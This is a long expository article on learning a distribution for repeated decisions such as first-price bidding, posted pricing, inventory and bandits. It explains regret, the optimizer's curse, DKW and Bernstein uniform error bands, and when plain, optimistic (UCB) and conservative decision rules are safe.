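# Optimistic and conservative estimates in online decisions, and why exploitation needs uniform error bounds

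## The problem of acting on an estimated distribution

Online decision-making under an unknown distribution means repeatedly making the same kind of choice when each result depends partly on chance and the odds have to be estimated from past results. "Online" here means only that the choices come one at a time. Examples include an advertiser bidding for space on a web page, a shop setting a price, a buyer deciding which offers are worth the cost of inspecting, and a retailer ordering stock before demand arrives.

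Economists long avoided this problem by assuming that the distribution was known. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) recounts that in auction theory the seller started with a probability distribution over what each buyer would pay, which in a wine or art sale often came from expert opinion. Internet platforms now run billions of auctions a day and keep most of the records, so sellers and bidders can estimate those distributions from data instead. Any such estimate is slightly wrong, and whether it is safe to act on depends on how large the errors can be and where they occur.

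### The distribution, its estimate and a running example

The usual way to describe the distribution of a numerical quantity is its cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), which is the probability that the quantity is at most x. The CDF rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, and it jumps at each atom, a value with positive probability.

As a running example, a bidder values an item at 1 and competes in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. The highest rival bid is either 0.2 or 0.55, each with probability 1/2, and the bidder wins ties. The probability F(b) that a bid of b wins is 0 for b < 0.2, 1/2 for 0.2 ≤ b < 0.55, and 1 for b ≥ 0.55. The expected profit from bidding b is (1 − b)F(b), the margin times the chance of winning. *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* (Han, Zhou and Weissman, 2020) uses the same formula with a general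 value v in place of 1.

A bid of 0.2 earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A bid of 0.55 earns 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, the most any bid can earn. A bid of 0.54 earns only 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23, because it costs almost as much as the best bid and wins half as often. Bidding slightly too high loses much less, since 0.56 still earns 0.44. The tie rule matters here only because the rival bids take particular values with positive probability. If the bidder lost ties, a bid of exactly 0.55 would win half the time, and the bidder would have to bid slightly more.

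The bidder needs F because the auction is first-price. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, and bidding one's true value is best whatever the rivals do. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidding one's true value earns nothing. As Han and colleagues describe, several advertising exchanges began switching to first-price auctions in 2017, and Google's exchange finished switching at the end of 2019, so many bidders had to learn how their rivals bid.

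The natural estimate of F is the empirical CDF, the share of observed values at or below x. Suppose the bidder has seen ten rival bids, six at 0.2 and four at 0.55. The estimated chance of winning with a bid of 0.2 is then 0.6, although the true chance is 0.5. The forecast profit from bidding 0.2 is 0.48, which is more than the 0.45 from bidding 0.55, so the bidder chooses 0.2 even though 0.55 is better. This mistake occurs whenever the share of low rival bids in the sample exceeds 0.5625 (0.45/0.8). That happens about 38% of the time with ten observations and still about 10% of the time with a hundred.

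### Regret and the cost of finding out

The standard measure of such losses is regret, the total payoff lost over all rounds compared with the best policy that knows the true distribution. In the running example, a bidder who always bids 0.2 loses 0.05 per auction, or 500 over 10,000 auctions, and one who always bids 0.54 loses 2,200. In both cases regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, because the bidder never improves. Researchers look for rules whose regret grows more slowly, typically like the square root of T or like T^(2/3), up to constants and logarithmic factors. At T = 10,000, the square root is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464.

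Some of the loss comes from exploration, which means acting to gain information, while exploitation means collecting payoff from what one already knows. Han and colleagues analyze the simplest way of dividing the two in auctions that announce only the winning bid. A bidder there sees the best rival bid only after losing, so the bidder explores by bidding 0 for about T^(2/3) of the T rounds. This gives an estimate of the distribution of the best rival bid that is accurate to about T^(−1/3), and the bidder then commits to the best bid under that estimate. Exploration loses about T^(2/3) in payoff. Exploitation loses about T^(−1/3) in each of up to T rounds, which also adds up to about T^(2/3). Over 10,000 auctions, the bidder deliberately loses about 464, estimates the distribution to within roughly 0.05, and gives up about as much payoff again by acting on that estimate. Han and colleagues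 also give better rules that reduce the total loss to about the square root of T.

These calculations assume that the distributions stay fixed, which may not hold in practice. Nedelec and colleagues point out that a large advertiser who meets the same seller billions of times may deliberately bid below its true value to distort what the seller learns. Learning can fail if an opponent can change the distributions from round to round. *Semi-Bandit Learning for Monotone Stochastic Optimization* (Agarwal, Ghuge and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, in one basic stopping problem, regret must then grow in proportion to T.

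### What the decision-maker gets to see

How fast an estimate improves depends on the feedback. With full feedback, the bidder sees the highest rival bid after every auction, won or lost. With yes-or-no feedback, often called bandit or binary feedback, the bidder learns only whether the bid won, and so whether the highest rival bid was at or below the bidder's own. Posted prices work the same way, since a shop sees whether the customer bought but not what the customer would have paid.

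With full feedback, the bidder in the running example will soon have seen both 0.2 and 0.55, so it will know exactly where the jumps are and only need to estimate their sizes. With yes-or-no feedback, a bidder who tries 0.5 and 0.6 many times each will find that 0.5 wins half the time and 0.6 always wins. The second jump is therefore above 0.5 and no higher than 0.6. The best bid could be anywhere in that range, and more tries at 0.5 and 0.6 will not narrow it.

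Stock records fall between these cases. A retailer who holds ten units and sells ten knows only that demand was at least ten. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) studies how well a retailer can order from such sales histories. The underlying decision is called the newsvendor problem, in which a retailer chooses an order quantity before knowing demand, then bears the cost of ordering too much or too little.

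### Which direction is favourable

An estimate can be made optimistic or conservative only if one direction is better for the decision maker. For a bidder, low rival bids are better because they make F higher, which raises (1 − b)F(b) at every bid b. For a seller, high buyer values are better. A posted price p sells with probability Pr(X ≥ p), where X is the buyer's value, and earns p × Pr(X ≥ p) on average. High values raise this probability and lower the CDF of X. A higher CDF therefore helps the bidder but hurts the seller.

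Stochastic dominance defines precisely what it means for one distribution to be higher than another. One distribution dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every threshold, or equivalently, if its CDF is at or below the other's everywhere. For example, a rival bid that is 0.2 or 0.55 with even odds dominates one that is 0.1 or 0.55 with even odds, and the bidder prefers to face the second. Some distributions can't be ranked this way. Compared with the rival in the running example, a rival who always bids 0.4 is harder to beat with a bid of 0.2 but easier to beat with a bid of 0.4, so neither distribution dominates the other.

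| Problem | Unknown quantity | Expected payoff | Favourable direction | Optimistic CDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price bidding | Highest rival bid | (v − b) × F(b) | Lower rival bids | Higher |
| Posted pricing | Buyer's value X | p × Pr(X ≥ p) | Higher values | Lower |
| Search with inspection costs | Value of each option | Best value found, less the cost of inspecting | Higher values | Lower |
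| Inventory, judged by profit | Demand | Sales revenue less the cost of the order | Higher demand | Lower |

The search row is the Pandora's box problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps the best value found. Agarwal and colleagues treat it together with posted pricing and the sale of a fixed number of airline seats to uncertain demand. In all three, a dominating distribution never lowers the best achievable payoff. For some problems the proof works by imitation. For example, someone packing a knapsack with items of random size does at least as well with smaller items, because they can treat the items as larger, leave the extra space empty, and match any plan made for the larger ones.

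For inventory, whether there is a favourable direction depends on how orders are scored. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) uses expected profit, which more demand never lowers. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) instead minimises the cost of unsold units and missed sales. Suppose a unit costs 0.5, sells for 1 and is worthless if left over, so that every unit of mismatch costs 0.5. If demand is certain to be 8, or certain to be 12, the best order has no mismatch cost. If demand is 8 or 12 with even odds, the best order has an average mismatch cost of 1. That distribution lies between the other two in the dominance order but is worse than both, so neither direction is favourable. Profit is the margin on total demand minus the mismatch cost, and the order cannot affect demand, so the best order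 and the regret are the same under both measures. A retailer who wants a favourable direction should therefore write the problem in terms of profit.

The term "up-monotone" can also confuse readers because papers define it differently. Hu and Ghuge (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, call a problem up-monotone when a dominating distribution makes the best result at least as good. Agarwal and colleagues call it up-monotone when a dominating distribution lowers the optimal value. The definitions agree for costs but are opposite for payoffs, so Pandora's box is up-monotone under Hu and Ghuge's definition and down-monotone under Agarwal and colleagues'.

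### Constraints on spending

Many advertisers maximise the value they win, rather than profit, subject to a return-on-investment (ROI) constraint, which requires the total value won to be at least a set multiple of the total paid. *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the behaviour of the overwhelming majority of automated bidders.

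In the running example, suppose the required multiple is 2. Bidding 0.2 wins value worth 0.5 per auction on average for a payment of 0.1, a multiple of 5. Bidding 0.55 wins value worth 1 for 0.55, a multiple of about 1.8, which breaks the constraint if the bidder does it every time. Such a bidder can win too little value or pay too much for it, so Deng and colleagues bound the regret and the overspend separately.

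### Three ways to use an estimate

Suppose the profit-maximising bidder estimates that the chance of winning is 0.5 at a bid of 0.2 and 1 at a bid of 0.55, with an error allowance of 0.1 on each estimate.

The greedy rule acts on the plain, unadjusted estimate. It compares forecasts of 0.40 for the low bid of 0.2 and 0.45 for the high bid of 0.55, and bids 0.55. An optimistic estimate shifts the plain one by its error allowance in the decision-maker's favour. Here it rises to 0.6 at the low bid and is capped at 1 at the high bid, so the forecasts become 0.48 and 0.45 and the bidder tries 0.2. A conservative estimate shifts the other way, to 0.4 and 0.9, so the forecasts become 0.32 and about 0.41 and the bidder returns to 0.55.

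All three approaches are in use. *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021) takes the plain approach to online advertising. It fits a model of the lowest price that would have won, uses the model's CDF to get the chance of winning at each bid, and chooses the bid with the highest expected surplus. Deng and colleagues use the optimistic version with full feedback, adding an allowance to the empirical CDF at every bid and capping the result at 1. In advertising, "shading" means bidding below one's value, while Hu and Ghuge use the word for shifting an estimated distribution to the favourable side.

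Each of the three has its own guarantee, but none is much use unless the allowance covers the error. The bidder compares every possible bid and takes the one with the best forecast, so an error over a narrow range of bids can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the estimate puts the second jump at 0.50 instead of 0.55 and is exactly right elsewhere, so that it is wrong over only one twentieth of the range of bids. A bid of 0.50 now has the best forecast, 0.50, but actually earns 0.25. The bidder loses 0.20 in every auction, compared with the best bid, for as long as the estimate stands.

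This kind of error can easily arise with yes-or-no feedback, since the bidder has tested only some bids and the jump may lie between two of them. Deng and colleagues say they did not simply reuse their full-feedback method because the largest gap between the estimated and the true CDF might be large, even after careful testing at the chosen points. Before committing to a bid, a price or an order, the decision-maker needs either a bound on the error at the worst point or a way of acting that stays safe without one.

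## Build an error bound that holds at every point at once

A 95% interval for the chance of winning with one particular bid is valid only if the bidder chose that bid before seeing the data. In practice the bidder looks at the forecasts for all the bids and picks the bid with the highest one. Luck in the data pushes some forecasts up and others down, so the highest forecast is more likely than the rest to be too high.

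### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, every option has a true value of zero, and the estimates are unbiased with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average shortfall is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten (Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*).

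The curse weakens slowly as the options' values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error that had understated the curse in such cases. When three options lie one standard deviation apart, the person picks the best one 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

The proof does not need normally distributed errors. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so A's error averages zero or more.

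The bidder in the running example suffers from the curse too. When the bidder chooses 0.2 because of a misleading sample of ten rival bids, the forecast profit averages 0.53 and the true profit is 0.40, even though the estimated chance of winning with 0.2 is unbiased.

Correlation between the estimates weakens the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options, each with a 50% chance of a high estimate and a 50% chance of a low one. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, that falls to 50% and the curse disappears. Estimates of F at neighbouring bids use the same observations and so have nearly the same error, which is why one allowance can cover infinitely many bids without becoming very wide.

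### One allowance for the whole curve

Let F̂ be the empirical CDF of N independent observations from the distribution F. In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz bounded the largest gap between the two curves, and in 1990 Pascal Massart found the best constant for their bound. The result, usually called the DKW inequality, is

P(sup |F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2Nε²),

where "sup" means the largest value over all x. Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the width of the band:

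ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. The width is √(3.69/400), or about 0.096, with N = 200, and about 0.043 with N = 1,000. Halving the width takes four times as much data.

With 200 observations, the usual 95% interval at a single point where F = 0.5 extends about 0.069 on either side of the estimate. A bound that covers the whole curve is about 40% wider. The formula for this uniform bound does not involve F, so the bidder can use it without knowing the shape of the distribution, and it holds whether or not the distribution has atoms.

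In the running example, the bidder makes a mistake when the estimated chance of winning with 0.2 exceeds 0.5625, which is 0.0625 above the truth. The DKW width drops below 0.0625 at 473 observations, so with that many observations the bidder chooses correctly with at least 95% probability. The actual chance of a mistake with 473 observations is about 0.3%, well below the 5% the bound allows, because the bound must hold for every distribution and every bid.

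Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, shows how a single failure probability can cover every point. The proof starts at the far right of the line, where F̂ and F both equal 1, and moves left. If k observations lie at or below the current point, each also lies at or below a given point further left with probability equal to F at the left point divided by F at the current one, so the number that do has a binomial distribution. From this count Reeve builds a quantity that behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, with an average of 1 at every step. By Doob's maximal inequality, the chance that this quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This bound covers the whole line, so there is no need to add up a separate failure probability for each point.

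### Union bounds over a grid

The DKW inequality requires the observed values themselves, but a bidder with yes-or-no feedback has only a win rate at each bid it has tried. The simplest way to cover several such estimates at once is a union bound. The chance that at least one of their error bounds fails is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure, even if the failures are not independent.

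Suppose the bidder tries each of ten bids 200 times. To keep the total failure probability at 5%, the bidder allows each bid a 0.5% chance of failure. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a single average, then gives a width of √(ln(2 × 10/0.05)/(2 × 200)), or about 0.122. If the bidder instead used ten separate 95% intervals with independent errors, at least one would fail about 40% of the time.

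Adding more bids to the grid widens the allowance only slowly. With a thousand bids and 200 tries at each, it would be about 0.163. The larger problem is the number of auctions, since trying ten bids 200 times each takes 2,000. A bidder who saw the highest rival bid in all 2,000 would have an allowance of about 0.030 at every bid, while the grid gives 0.122 at ten bids and no direct estimate between them.

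A union bound can cover a whole curve if the data consist of full observations, because a CDF never falls as x rises. For a continuous F, 99 points can divide the probability into 100 equal parts. F rises by only 0.01 between two neighbouring points, so the error there is at most the error at one of the two points plus 0.01. With 200 observations, a union bound over the 99 points gives about 0.144, so the error anywhere on the curve is at most about 0.154. The bidder doesn't need to know where the points are, because they are used only in the proof. The DKW width of 0.096 is much tighter, because the union bound doesn't account for how similar the errors at neighbouring points are.

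### Looking at the data as they arrive

The DKW band is valid for a number of observations chosen in advance. A bidder who updates the estimate after every auction violates that condition, because they act on a new band each time and any of these bands could miss the true curve.

The same problem arises when researchers check an experiment's results early, which statisticians call peeking. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) study surveys in which respondents choose between randomly generated profiles. They warn that repeatedly checking a standard test as answers come in can make researchers far more likely to find an effect that does not exist. If the checking never stops, the chance that an ordinary confidence interval misses the true value at least once approaches 1 (*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*,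 2022).

Ordinary intervals eventually fail because their width shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the number of observations so far. For a continuous distribution, the largest gap between F̂ and F repeatedly returns to about √(ln ln t/(2t)), which is larger than any fixed multiple of 1/√t once t is large enough. The double logarithm grows very slowly, so a band needs only a little extra width to stay valid forever.

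Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, give a band that holds at every point and at every time. They divide time into periods that grow geometrically, bound the largest error within each, and give later periods smaller shares of the failure probability. At 95% confidence, the width after t observations is

0.85 × √((ln ln(et) + 8.3)/t).

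A bidder who knows the number of rounds can instead use the DKW inequality with a union bound over time. With 10,000 rounds, splitting the 5% failure probability equally gives each round 0.0005%. The table compares these widths with those of a DKW band that is checked only once.

| Observations | One look, chosen in advance | Union bound over 10,000 rounds | Howard and Ramdas, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
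| 200 | 0.096 | 0.180 | 0.191 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

Both corrections roughly double the width. The simple union bound is slightly tighter over 10,000 rounds, but the bidder must fix the number of rounds in advance, while Howard and Ramdas's band stays valid however long the bidding goes on.

A bidder or searcher may need this protection even when it checks its estimate only once, because the number of observations can depend on the results. In the Pandora's box problem, the searcher sees a box's value only by opening the box, and whether it does so depends on what earlier searches found. Hu and Ghuge handle this by imagining that a list of T values is drawn in advance for each of the n boxes, and that each opening reveals the next value on that box's list. The bound then has to hold for the first m entries of every list, for every m up to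 T. This gives nT events, and each gets an equal share of the failure probability.

All these bands assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates the average of the distributions the rival used in each round, given the history so far. The width of its band at a point x depends on how many times a new observation has landed between the two earlier observations closest to x on either side. With independent data from a continuous distribution, this count grows only like the logarithm of t, and the band narrows at the rate √(ln t/t). If the rival places every bid inside the current gap around x, the band at x stays too wide to be informative.

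No method can fully avoid this. Suppose a rival tosses a fair coin each round to choose between a low and a high bid. If it bids low, it picks the next pair of bids from between the two. If it bids high, it picks the next pair from just above the high bid, but below any earlier high bid that it passed over. The bids keep rising but stay below some point x, so the empirical CDF at x is always 1. Before each toss, however, the chance of a bid below x was only 1/2 in the rounds when the rival went on to bid low, and 1 in the others. Each kind makes up about half the rounds, so the average chance is about 3/4 and the gap stays near 1/4.

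### A band that narrows near 0 and 1

A DKW band has the same width everywhere, but the uncertainty of the estimate varies with x. The standard deviation of F̂(x) is √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/N), which is largest where F(x) = 0.5 and falls towards zero as F(x) approaches 0 or 1. With 10,000 observations, it is 0.005 where F(x) = 0.5 and about 0.001 where F(x) = 0.01.

A Bernstein band takes advantage of this. Hu and Ghuge use a version in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every x at once:

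|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ √(2F(x)(1 − F(x))L/N) + L/N, where L = ln(2N/δ).

The first term shrinks as the standard deviation does. The second is small but stays the same even where F(x) is 0 or 1. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, L is about 12.9, and the two bands compare as follows.

| True F(x) | Constant width (DKW) | Bernstein width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0136 | 0.0267 |
| 0.1 | 0.0136 | 0.0165 |
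| 0.05 | 0.0136 | 0.0124 |
| 0.01 | 0.0136 | 0.0063 |
| 0.001 | 0.0136 | 0.0029 |

By symmetry, the same widths apply at 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999. The Bernstein band is about twice as wide in the middle because its logarithm contains N, and it is narrower only within about 6% of either end. A variance-sensitive bound from Reeve, applied in both directions, is tighter than Hu and Ghuge's formula where F(x) = 0.01, giving about 0.005.

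The gain from any such band is limited. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove that, except at the extreme ends, the error is at most √(Δ × min(F, 1 − F)) with a failure probability that falls exponentially in ΔN. They also show that no bound can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They don't specify their constants, so a bidder cannot compute a band from the result.

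The width of a Bernstein band depends on the unknown F(x), so the decision-maker keeps every value of F(x) that is compatible with the observed share. If 1% of 10,000 observations lie at or below x, the upper limit on F(x) is 0.018 with the Bernstein band and 0.024 with the DKW band. With 1,000 observations and the same 1% share, both upper limits are about 0.053.

One can also use both bands, giving each a failure probability of 2.5% and taking the narrower one at each point. This raises the DKW width from 0.0136 to 0.0148 and keeps nearly all of the Bernstein band's advantage at the ends.

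*Uniform mean estimation for monotonic processes* (Clerico, Flynn and Rebeschini, 2025) builds a band that adapts to the variance and stays valid over time. For each possible value of F(x), an imagined gambler bets against that value as the data arrive. If the value is right, the game is fair and the gambler rarely becomes rich. The band consists of the values against which the gambler has not won much. Because a CDF never decreases, the result extends to every x. In the paper's simulations, this band is often tighter than Howard and Ramdas's variance-adaptive one.

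### From an error in the CDF to an error in the payoff

The last step is to turn the error in F into an error in profit, which is what the bidder cares about. Expected profit is (v − b)F(b), so if the estimate of F(b) is off by at most ε, the forecast profit is off by at most (v − b)ε. With v = 1 and 1,000 observations, this bound is 0.034 for a bid of 0.2 and 0.019 for a bid of 0.55.

Multiplying by the price also shows why the ends of the curve matter to a seller. Suppose 1% of customers buy at a price of 50, which gives an average revenue of 0.50 per customer. After the seller has learned the values of 10,000 customers, the DKW width of 0.0136 allows an error of 0.68 in the forecast revenue per customer, which is more than the revenue itself. The Bernstein width of 0.0063 allows an error of about 0.32.

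Other payoffs change with the unknown quantity X in more than one step. For example, an inventory order earns more with each extra unit of demand until the stock runs out. Any payoff that rises with X from 0 to a maximum M is equivalent to a sum of small steps, each of which adds a fixed amount once X passes some threshold. The expected value of a step is its height times the chance that X passes the threshold. The band limits the error in that chance to ε, so the error for each step is at most its height times ε. The heights add up to M, so the total error is at most Mε. This argument gives no bound for a payoff with no upper limit.

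If a payoff rises and falls, the downward steps count as well, and M gives way to the total variation V, the sum of all the rises and falls:

|expected payoff under F̂ − expected payoff under F| ≤ Vε.

A retailer orders 10 units at 0.5 each and sells them at 1. Profit ranges from −5 with no demand to 5 with demand of 10 or more, so V is 10. With 1,000 observations of demand, the forecast profit is within about 0.43 of the true expected profit.

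A bounded payoff can still have a large estimation error, even when the two CDFs are close. Suppose the payoff is 1 if X equals one of the values already observed, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 under the empirical distribution, but 0 under F if F is continuous. The payoff goes up and down once for every distinct observed value, so its variation V grows with the data. The payoffs in bidding, posted pricing and inventory avoid this problem because their variation does not depend on the sample.

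The band also gives bounds on many other quantities, with no additional failure probability. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the DKW band to bound quantiles and the average of the worst outcomes, both of which may matter more than the mean to a cautious decision-maker.

Suppose now that every action's forecast is within η of its true payoff. Let A be the action with the highest forecast and B the truly best action. Then

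true payoff of A ≥ forecast for A − η ≥ forecast for B − η ≥ true payoff of B − 2η.

Choosing the action with the highest forecast therefore loses at most 2η compared with the best action. The optimizer's curse still applies, but the chosen forecast is at most η too high. For the bidder with v = 1, η is at most ε, so the loss per auction is at most 2ε, which is about 0.19 with 200 observations and 0.086 with 1,000.

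The first inequality needs a bound that holds at every point at once, because A depends on the data. B depends only on the true distribution, so a bound at a single point would be enough for it.

Errors also add up when a decision depends on several unknown distributions. If a searcher has n boxes, swapping the estimated distributions for the true ones, one box at a time, changes the expected payoff by at most Vε per box, or nVε in total. Hu and Ghuge reduce this bound by measuring errors with Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. They weight each box's squared error by the chance that the searcher opens it, add the results and take the square root. With 100 boxes that the searcher always opens and knows equally well, the total error is about 10 times the error for one box instead of 100 times.

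This improvement depends on the Bernstein band. Hu and Ghuge prove that an earlier algorithm, which shifts each CDF by a constant width, can have regret proportional to the number of rounds T when T is about n². On the same problems, their own algorithm's regret is smaller by a factor of about √n, up to logarithmic terms.

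## Choose whether to lean up, lean down or use the estimate as it stands

The 2η bound uses the same error allowance for every action, but a decision-maker usually knows some options much better than others. A shop may have thousands of sales records at its usual price and a dozen at any other. How much it can lose then depends on which prices have large estimation errors and on whether it leans its estimates up, down or not at all.

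### What each rule can lose

Let μ(a) be the true average payoff of option a, m(a) its estimate and b(a) its width (here, b is not a bid). The widths are valid if |m(a) − μ(a)| ≤ b(a) for every option at once. "Best" means the option with the highest μ(a), and "chosen" means the option a rule picks.

The plain rule picks the option with the highest m(a), so

μ(chosen) ≥ m(chosen) − b(chosen) ≥ m(best) − b(chosen) ≥ μ(best) − b(best) − b(chosen).

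The optimistic rule picks the highest m(a) + b(a), so

μ(best) ≤ m(best) + b(best) ≤ m(chosen) + b(chosen) ≤ μ(chosen) + 2b(chosen).

The conservative rule picks the highest m(a) − b(a), so

μ(chosen) ≥ m(chosen) − b(chosen) ≥ m(best) − b(best) ≥ μ(best) − 2b(best).

In each line the middle step uses the rule and the outer steps use validity.

| Rule | Picks the highest | Loses at most |
|---|---|---|
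| Plain | m(a) | b(best) + b(chosen) |
| Optimistic | m(a) + b(a) | 2b(chosen) |
| Conservative | m(a) − b(a) | 2b(best) |

The third derivation also works with any other option i in place of the best one, so the conservative choice is never worse than μ(i) − 2b(i). It therefore does at least nearly as well as every option that the data cover well, even if none of them is the best.

If all the widths are equal, the three rules pick the same option. They disagreed in the running example because an error of 0.1 in the chance of winning changes the forecast profit by 0.08 at a bid of 0.2 but by at most 0.045 at a bid of 0.55.

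### Widths must be valid everywhere but need not be small everywhere

All three derivations need valid widths at the chosen option and at the best one. Nobody knows in advance which options those will be, so the widths must be valid at every option.

The rules differ in which options must have small widths to keep the loss small. The plain rule might choose any option, so guaranteeing a small loss before seeing the data requires small widths at nearly every option. The conservative rule requires a small width only at the best option, or at another good one. The optimistic rule requires a small width at the option it chooses, which is awkward because the rule favours options with large widths.

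*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a general version of this asymmetry. The loss from picking the option with the highest score is at most the sum of two quantities. The first is small if there is a good option whose score is not much too low, and the second is the largest overestimate at any option. The paper also shows that the bound is tight, so one large overestimate can ruin the decision, while a large underestimate at a mediocre option does no harm.

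A small uniform (sup-norm) error is therefore enough for safe exploitation, but it is not always necessary. The plain rule still works when there are large errors at options that cannot be the best. In the running example, a bid of 0.95 earns at most 0.05 per auction even if it always wins, so a bidder who knows nothing about F(0.95) will still never prefer it to a bid with a forecast payoff of 0.45. The conservative rule still works when there are large errors at any option other than a good one, provided that the widths there are large enough to cover the errors.

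Every rule needs valid widths. The earlier estimate puts the rival's second jump at 0.50 instead of 0.55, so at a bid of 0.50 the estimated chance of winning is 1 and the true chance is 1/2. A valid width there is at least 0.5. With a width of 0.5, the conservative forecast for a bid of 0.50 falls to 0.25 and the bidder stays at 0.55. If the bidder instead assumes an error of 0.05 at every bid, the conservative forecasts are 0.475 for a bid of 0.50 and about 0.43 for a bid of 0.55, so the bidder chooses 0.50, as the plain rule would.

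Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) make the same distinction in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*. They call a set of candidate models "pessimism-valid" if, with a stated probability, it contains the true model and every model in it lies within β of the true one. The first condition keeps the pessimistic estimate from exceeding the true value, and the second limits how far below the true value it can fall.

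### Ten trials against ten thousand

Suppose each trial of an option gives a reward of 0 or 1. Option A has averaged 0.50 over 10,000 trials, and option B has averaged 0.60 over 10. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the two options gives these widths at 95% confidence.

| Option | Trials | Estimate | Width | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.485 | 0.515 |
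| B | 10 | 0.60 | 0.468 | 0.132 | 1 (capped) |

The plain rule picks B because B's estimate of 0.60 is higher than A's 0.50. The optimistic rule also picks B because B's upper bound of 1 is higher than A's 0.515. The conservative rule picks A because A's lower bound of 0.485 is higher than B's 0.132.

If the decision-maker will choose thousands of times and sees every result, B is clearly worth more trials. Another hundred trials lose about 10 if B's true average is 0.40, while switching to B for 10,000 rounds gains about 1,000 if it is 0.60.

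The usual advice to be cautious doesn't clearly settle a single irreversible choice. Someone who wants the highest guaranteed payoff would choose A, which guarantees at least 0.485, compared with 0.132 for B. Someone who wants to limit the largest possible regret would choose B, which could fall short of A by at most 0.383 (0.515 − 0.132), while A could fall short of B by as much as 0.515 (1 − 0.485). A person who considered every average for B equally likely before the trials would, after six successes in ten, put the chance that B's average is above 0.50 at about 73%.

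The case for A is much stronger when B is one of many poorly tested options, because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose 100 options each have a true average of 0.30 and ten trials. The chance that at least one shows an average of 0.60 or more is about 99%, so the plain rule almost always picks an option whose true average is 0.20 lower than A's. A union bound over all 101 options gives a width of 0.64 at ten trials, so no poorly tested option can have a lower limit above 0.36 and the conservative rule always keeps A.

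### Lean up while learning continues

Suppose a learner knows that one option always pays 0.5. A second option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, but the learner can find this out only by trying it. The learner tries it once, then follows the plain rule and keeps playing it as long as its average is at least 0.5. The average drops below 0.5 as soon as failures outnumber successes. By the gambler's ruin formula, the chance that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. From then on the learner plays the first option, learns nothing more about the second, and loses an average of 0.1 per round. A conservative learner does even worse, because one success is not enough to raise the second option's lower limit above 0.5, so it goes back to the first option after a single try.

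An optimistic learner avoids this trap because trying an option makes its width smaller. Either the chosen option is nearly as good as its upper limit, in which case the learner loses little, or the new result lowers the limit and the learner soon moves on. The standard version is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents UCB1, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002. After playing each option once, the learner plays the option with the highest

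m(a) + √(3 ln t / (2n(a))),

where t is the round and n(a) is the number of times the learner has played a so far. The logarithm keeps the allowance valid as the rounds go by. It also means that a neglected option's allowance slowly grows, so an early run of bad luck cannot exclude the option forever.

Adding up the loss of at most 2b(chosen) per round gives the regret bound. The width after n plays is √(c/n), where c contains the logarithmic factor. Playing one option n times adds at most about 2√c × (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n) to the regret, which is less than 4√(cn). With K options and T rounds, the total is largest when the learner plays every option equally often, which gives 4√(cKT). The first play of each option adds at most K more. *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (2020) gives the same argument and stresses its one condition, that the intervals hold in every round.

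These totals can be large. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) quotes an explicit version, 8√(KT ln T) plus three times the sum of the gaps between each option and the best. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 7,700 out of a maximum possible loss of 10,000. With a million rounds it is about 94,000, or 9% of the maximum. *Little Exploration is All You Need* (2023) cites a worst-case lower bound of order √(KT), so no rule can improve much on the growth rate in the worst case.

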